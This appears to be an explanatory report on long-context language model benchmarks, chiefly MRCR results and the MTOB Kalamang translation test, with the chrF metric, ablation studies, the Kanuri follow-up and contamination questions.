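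In *UNREAL*, Ginsburg (2026) used a language model's internal representations to choose relevant passages from a long prompt and removed the rest before the model answered. One of the tests was NoLiMa, in which the needle and question share almost no words. A typical question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model needs the fact that the museum is in Helsinki.

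At 128,000 tokens, removing the other passages raised accuracy on NoLiMa from 1.0% to 24.8%. On LV-Eval, another test of long inputs, it raised the score at 256,000 tokens only from 50.0% to 54.7%. Irrelevant text caused some of the failures, but about three-quarters of the NoLiMa questions were still unanswered or wrong after the removal.

### Results in 2026

Developers now often compare models on a version of MRCR that OpenAI released. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) traces it to the task in Google's report on Gemini 1.5. According to *OpenAI MRCR*, EvalScope's guide to running the test, each test conversation contains two, four or eight similar items, and the score depends on how closely the model's text matches the correct answer. An average of 75% can therefore include partly correct answers.

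The table shows results for the version with eight items. The first three come from *Long Context Benchmarks*, a March 2026 comparison, and OpenAI published the last two with GPT-6 Astra in September.

| Model | Prompt length (tokens) | MRCR score, eight items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
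| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro's 24.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 75% come from different versions of the test, so they don't show that Google's models had become worse. The OpenAI models can be compared with one another, and their score rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in six months. Astra scored 100% on prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. Willison, who had not yet tried the model, wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long prompts.

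MRCR requires a model to find a passage that stays the same, but many documents describe things that change, such as a variable in a program or the owner of an object in a story. *StateBench* (Wiggers, 2026) introduced a test from the research institute Ai2 that measures whether models can track such changes. If John gives Mary the knife in a mystery novel, a model has to use that fact to work out who has it afterward, and a later passage may change the answer again.

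Mai and Attia note that a model that accepts long inputs does not necessarily use them well. RULER is a set of 13 tasks that includes needle tests but also requires models to follow chains of facts, combine information from across the input and answer questions. Subquadratic reported that SubQ Savant scored 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens.

In October 2026, the start-up Mirendil announced Fern, a model with a 10-million-token window. Mirendil (2026) describes this as enough for days of work by an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools. The window can hold nearly 500,000 lines of code, according to *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026). Mirendil used the RULER benchmark to confirm that the model's basic long-context abilities worked and promised fuller results later.

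In mid-November, access to Fern was still "coming soon", according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026). Until access opens, outside testers cannot give Fern the kind of request that Gemini 1.5 Pro failed in GDELT's test, such as listing every mention of a name in an unfamiliar document.

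## Did it learn to translate Kalamang from a grammar book?

Gemini 1.5 Pro learned enough Kalamang from its prompt to match a person who had studied the same materials, at least on an automatic score, though neither became fluent. Later experiments with other models suggest that most of this ability comes from the translated words and sentences in the prompt, and little from the book's explanations of grammar.

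### The language and the test

Kalamang, a Papuan language from the Karas Islands off the coast of West Papua in eastern Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers. The linguist Eline Visser published a Kalamang dictionary in 2020 and a grammar of about 500 pages in 2022. There is almost no other Kalamang text on the web that a language model could have learned from in training.

Visser, Garrett Tanzer and three other researchers used her work to build a test called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). They had the permission of the Kalamang-speaking community, according to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*. The model receives the grammar, a word list and about 400 sentences in both Kalamang and English. It then translates 50 sentences into Kalamang and another 50 into English.

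These materials take up far less than a million tokens. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, counted about 113,000 tokens in the book, word list and sentences together, using a tool that treats most words as one token. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, put the book alone at 484,000 tokens. Language models split unfamiliar words into several tokens, which probably explains much of the difference.

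By the higher count, the book filled about half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's context window and was more than twice the size of Claude 2.1's. Models with smaller windows could take in only part of it. The MTOB team prepared a medium-sized version. *SIEVE* (2026), a later study that used this version, puts it at about 50,000 tokens.

### How chrF scores a translation

MTOB uses chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that Maja Popović published in 2015. It compares the sequences of characters in a translation with those in a reference translation:

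chrF = 100 × (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

P is the share of the translation's character sequences that also occur in the reference. R is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation. Both are averages over sequences of one to six characters. β is usually 2, which gives R more weight than P.

For example, the Kalamang sentence *mu kiem* means "They run". Suppose a model translates it as "They ran". Without the space, each version has seven letters, of which six match. For sequences of two to six letters, the matches are 4 out of 6, 3 out of 5, 2 out of 4, 1 out of 3 and 0 out of 2. Precision and recall both average 0.493, so the chrF score is 49.3.

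If the model instead writes "They run fast", every sequence in the reference occurs in the translation and R is 1. The extra word lowers P to 0.509, and the score is 83.8. One wrong vowel lowers the score far more than an invented detail does. chrF measures similarity in spelling, which often but not always goes with similarity in meaning.

A variant called chrF++ also counts single words and pairs of words, so it is more sensitive to word order. It tends to give somewhat lower scores than chrF, and the two kinds of score can't be compared directly.

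### What Google claimed

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) quotes the main scores for translation from English into Kalamang. It also repeats Google's experiment with Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which has a context window of the same size.

| Translator | chrF into Kalamang |
|---|---:|
| Best model in the original MTOB study | 45.8 |
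| GPT-4.1, outside reproduction | 56.6 |
| Person using the same materials | 57.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, outside reproduction | 59.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's test | 59.1 |

The 13-point lead over the earlier model is large, but the two-point lead over the person is too small to matter. Shaw and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of about three points for GPT-4.1's score on this test, and Aycock and colleagues cite research showing that two systems must differ by about three chrF points before 90% of people agree on which is better.

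The person was Tanzer himself. He read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, looking things up in the parallel sentences and on the internet. His score is that of a diligent beginner with reference works, and a native speaker would presumably do much better.

Google kept to this limit in its wording. Machel Reid, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Gartenberg that the model learned to translate "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". He added that the prompt contained example sentences as well as the grammar. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* reports that Jeff Dean described the result more loosely in his launch-day post, as "language learning from a single grammar book".

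Slator also quotes a sceptic who asked whether any of the 200 people able to judge the translations had done so. Google did collect human ratings, but according to Aycock and colleagues, the rater was the non-fluent person who had produced the human translations, so he was rating his own work alongside the model's.

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) write in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that the models in both the MTOB study and Google's study failed to match the human. That conflicts with the chrF scores for translation into Kalamang, though it could be true of the ratings or of translation into English. Reid's claim covered only translation into Kalamang, where the chrF scores support it.

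### Examples or explanations?

A grammar book contains explanations and examples. Visser's explanations are in technical prose for other linguists. One passage describes how the ending *-et* turns *leng*, "village", into *lenget*, "villager". Her examples give a Kalamang sentence, a word-by-word analysis and an English translation. Aycock and colleagues separated the explanations from the examples by hand to find out which the model used.

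They tested the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash because Pro would have cost too much. They combined the two sets of test sentences into one set of 100, used it for both translation directions, and scored the results with chrF++.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (zero-shot) | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
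| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| A few examples chosen for each sentence | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book. Given only the examples, the model translated into English as well as it did with the whole book, but scored 3.6 points lower when translating into Kalamang. That gap shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers put the examples into a cleaner format.

The last row of the table casts doubt on the idea that a model benefits from having the whole book. For each word in a test sentence, the researchers picked five example sentences with similar words. Prompts with only these examples averaged fewer than 1,000 tokens, yet they scored 4.5 points higher than the full book for translation into Kalamang. One translation into English shows how the extra text could make the result worse. The correct answer was "He has a kidney-disease". The model wrote "He is sick"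 with the examples alone and "He/She is not sick" with the whole book.

Aycock and colleagues argue that the whole book scored slightly higher than its examples alone because it supplied more of the vocabulary, and that the model learned nothing measurable from the grammar rules. Of the 374 different words in the correct Kalamang translations, the whole book includes 45.7%, the examples 41.4% and the explanations 35.0%. Across 17 prompts, a linear fit between this coverage and the score explained 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang and 87% for translation into English.

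The overall pattern is convincing, but the line fits the scores too loosely to explain a difference of only 3.6 points. Translation into Kalamang scored 26.6 with the book's full list of example sentences and 38.9 with selections from that list, though the analysis assigns both the same coverage of 46.3%. Something besides vocabulary caused that 12-point difference, so the explanations could still have contributed a little.

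The score for explanations alone doesn't show whether the grammatical rules helped. It was twice the zero-shot score, but the gain may have come from the many Kalamang words that the explanations mention along with their meanings. The score was still low, but that could be due to missing vocabulary rather than useless rules, since almost two-thirds of the words the model needed were not in that prompt.

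A fairer test of the book's explanations is to add them to all the other material. With the book's example sentences, the word list and the 400 parallel sentences, Flash scored 40.7 into Kalamang and 46.6 into English. With the whole book in place of the example sentences, it scored 43.7 and 46.1. The explanations therefore added at most three points for translation into Kalamang and nothing for translation into English, while making the prompt almost four times as long.

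The researchers found much the same for Nepali and Guarani, which the model already knew to some extent. For translation into Guarani, the score fell from 26.6 with no material to 25.8 with the examples alone and to 22.2 with the whole book.

They also trained NLLB, a conventional translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 1,200 sentence pairs from the book. The training took an hour on one graphics chip. NLLB scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Flash with the whole book, but only 28.6 into English, where Flash scored 34.4. For translation into Kalamang, an hour of training may therefore be cheaper than sending a book with every request.

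None of this tests Gemini 1.5 Pro directly. Flash scored well below Pro even with all the materials, and the switch from chrF to chrF++ probably explains only a few points of the gap. A stronger model might learn more from an explanation.

Aycock and colleagues also question MTOB's test set and human baseline. The test set has only 100 short, easy sentences, while translation tests usually have at least 500. The human baseline is imperfect because a person can learn from the test sentences while working through them. This would have raised the human score, so the comparison would understate how well Gemini did.

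### A stronger model and a second language

Shaw and colleagues repeated the comparison on Kalamang with GPT-4.1, which came close to Gemini 1.5 Pro on this test. Translating into Kalamang, it scored 17.4 chrF zero-shot, 44.7 with the grammar only, 56.7 with parallel sentences only and 58.2 with both. Adding the grammar to the parallel sentences raised the score by 1.5 points, about half a standard deviation. The grammar alone raised it by 27 points, far more than Flash gained from the explanations, but the "grammar only" prompt may have included the many example sentences in Visser's book.

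The team then turned to Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria and neighbouring countries. They chose a 373-page grammar from 1981 that nobody had digitised, so GPT-4.1 could not have seen it in training. Native speakers translated two sets of 1,000 English sentences, one using general dictionary words and the other using terms from health and humanitarian work. The researchers expected the grammar to help most with the second set, because health and humanitarian topics were further from the book's examples.

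The model translated about 100 sentences from each set. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri also translated 102 of the general sentences using the grammar and a dictionary. He analysed each English sentence, looked up its words, then searched the grammar for the relevant sections and adjusted the word forms.

Native speakers compared each translation with a native speaker's, without seeing the English, and chose the more natural one. To test accuracy, other speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original. The researchers scaled the scores so that 100% would mean the judges could not tell the translations from a native speaker's.

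| Translator and materials | chrF | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General: GPT-4.1 with grammar | 17.7 | 9% | 21% |
| General: GPT-4.1 with parallel sentences | 19.2 | 15% | 29% |
| General: linguist with grammar | 19.3 | 12% | 27% |
| Humanitarian: GPT-4.1 with grammar | 23.4 | 7% | 35% |
| Humanitarian: GPT-4.1 with parallel sentences | 24.3 | 9% | 35% |

On this scale, 15% means that speakers preferred the model's sentence about 8% of the time. The linguist did about as well as the model, so Google's comparison with a human learner also held for Kanuri, but most speakers would find both sets of translations poor. The grammar did not help with the humanitarian sentences either. Most of the differences between materials are within the margin of error, so the safe conclusion is that the full grammar had no visible benefit over its examples alone.

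The Kanuri scores were also 30 to 40 points lower than those for Kalamang, partly because the Kanuri sentences were harder. A typical one was about someone who decides after graduating to travel and see where life takes her. On simple sentences from a Kanuri language course, GPT-4.1 scored 32.6 when given parallel sentences, up from 19.2 but still far below its 56.7 for Kalamang. The high Kalamang scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work for another language, or for the things its speakers want to translate.

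### Can models apply grammatical rules at all?

Petty and colleagues tested this with invented languages, which no model could have seen before. The prompt contained a complete set of paired rules and no example translations. In one illustration, an English rule places the verb before its object and the matching Japanese rule places it after. Other rules pair individual words, so "open the box" becomes *hako wo akemasu*. Because the rules determine the correct translation, the researchers could check for an exact match instead of using chrF.

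GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as grammars grew towards the several thousand rules that a human language needs, and fell noticeably once sentences exceeded 20 words. Changing the word order made little difference. The most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated and omitting a word.

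GPT-5 could therefore follow grammatical rules without examples, which the results with Flash had left in doubt. But these rules were formal and unambiguous, while Visser's are in prose and have exceptions. The main difficulty was keeping track of many rules and words, and accuracy on other tasks also falls as inputs grow. Kalamang's dictionary alone has more than 3,000 entries.

One response is to give the model only the relevant parts of the materials. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use such extracts. Each prompt contained two dictionary entries per word, up to five similar sentence pairs and two passages of grammar. The model produced several translations, and the training reinforced those with higher chrF scores. The training used other languages but not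 Kalamang.

On a scale from 0 to 1, its score for translating into Kalamang rose from 0.256 to 0.346. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same languages reached only 0.286. The gain suggests that using reference materials is partly a general skill that a model can learn from one set of languages and apply to another. Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored far higher, at 0.59, but it had the whole book and was presumably a much larger model.

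The researchers also trained versions that each left out one kind of material. Leaving out the dictionary lowered the Kalamang score to 0.263, and leaving out the sentence pairs lowered it to 0.273. Without the grammar passages, it was still 0.332. This agrees with the earlier studies, but a simple search for matching characters selected the passages and may often have missed the rule that mattered. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites separate evidence that finding the right rule is a bottleneck and that models also struggle to apply complex rules.

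Another approach uses the grammar to create more sentence pairs, the material models use best. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model an existing sentence pair and relevant parts of the grammar, and has it write new pairs. From a Kalamang sentence about hugging a scared woman, it produced versions with a good woman and a slow woman. The translation model trains on the new pairs and never has to interpret the grammar's explanations.

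### Had the models seen Kalamang before?

Google's argument depends on the model having learned Kalamang from the prompt. Aycock and colleagues point out that the test sentences have been online since November 2020 as part of Visser's dictionary, but they consider this unimportant because Flash did so badly without any materials. A zero-shot score of 11.0 makes it unlikely that the model had memorised the answers, though it could still have faintly remembered some material that the prompt helped it recall.

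Later models are more likely to have been trained on Kalamang text, since the grammar and many papers about MTOB are now public. The zero-shot scores of GPT-4.1 (17.4) and of the small model that Šnajdr and colleagues started from (14.7 on the same scale) are still low. Neither score covers the largest models of 2026, so anyone using MTOB to test those would first need to measure how well they translate Kalamang without reference material in the prompt.
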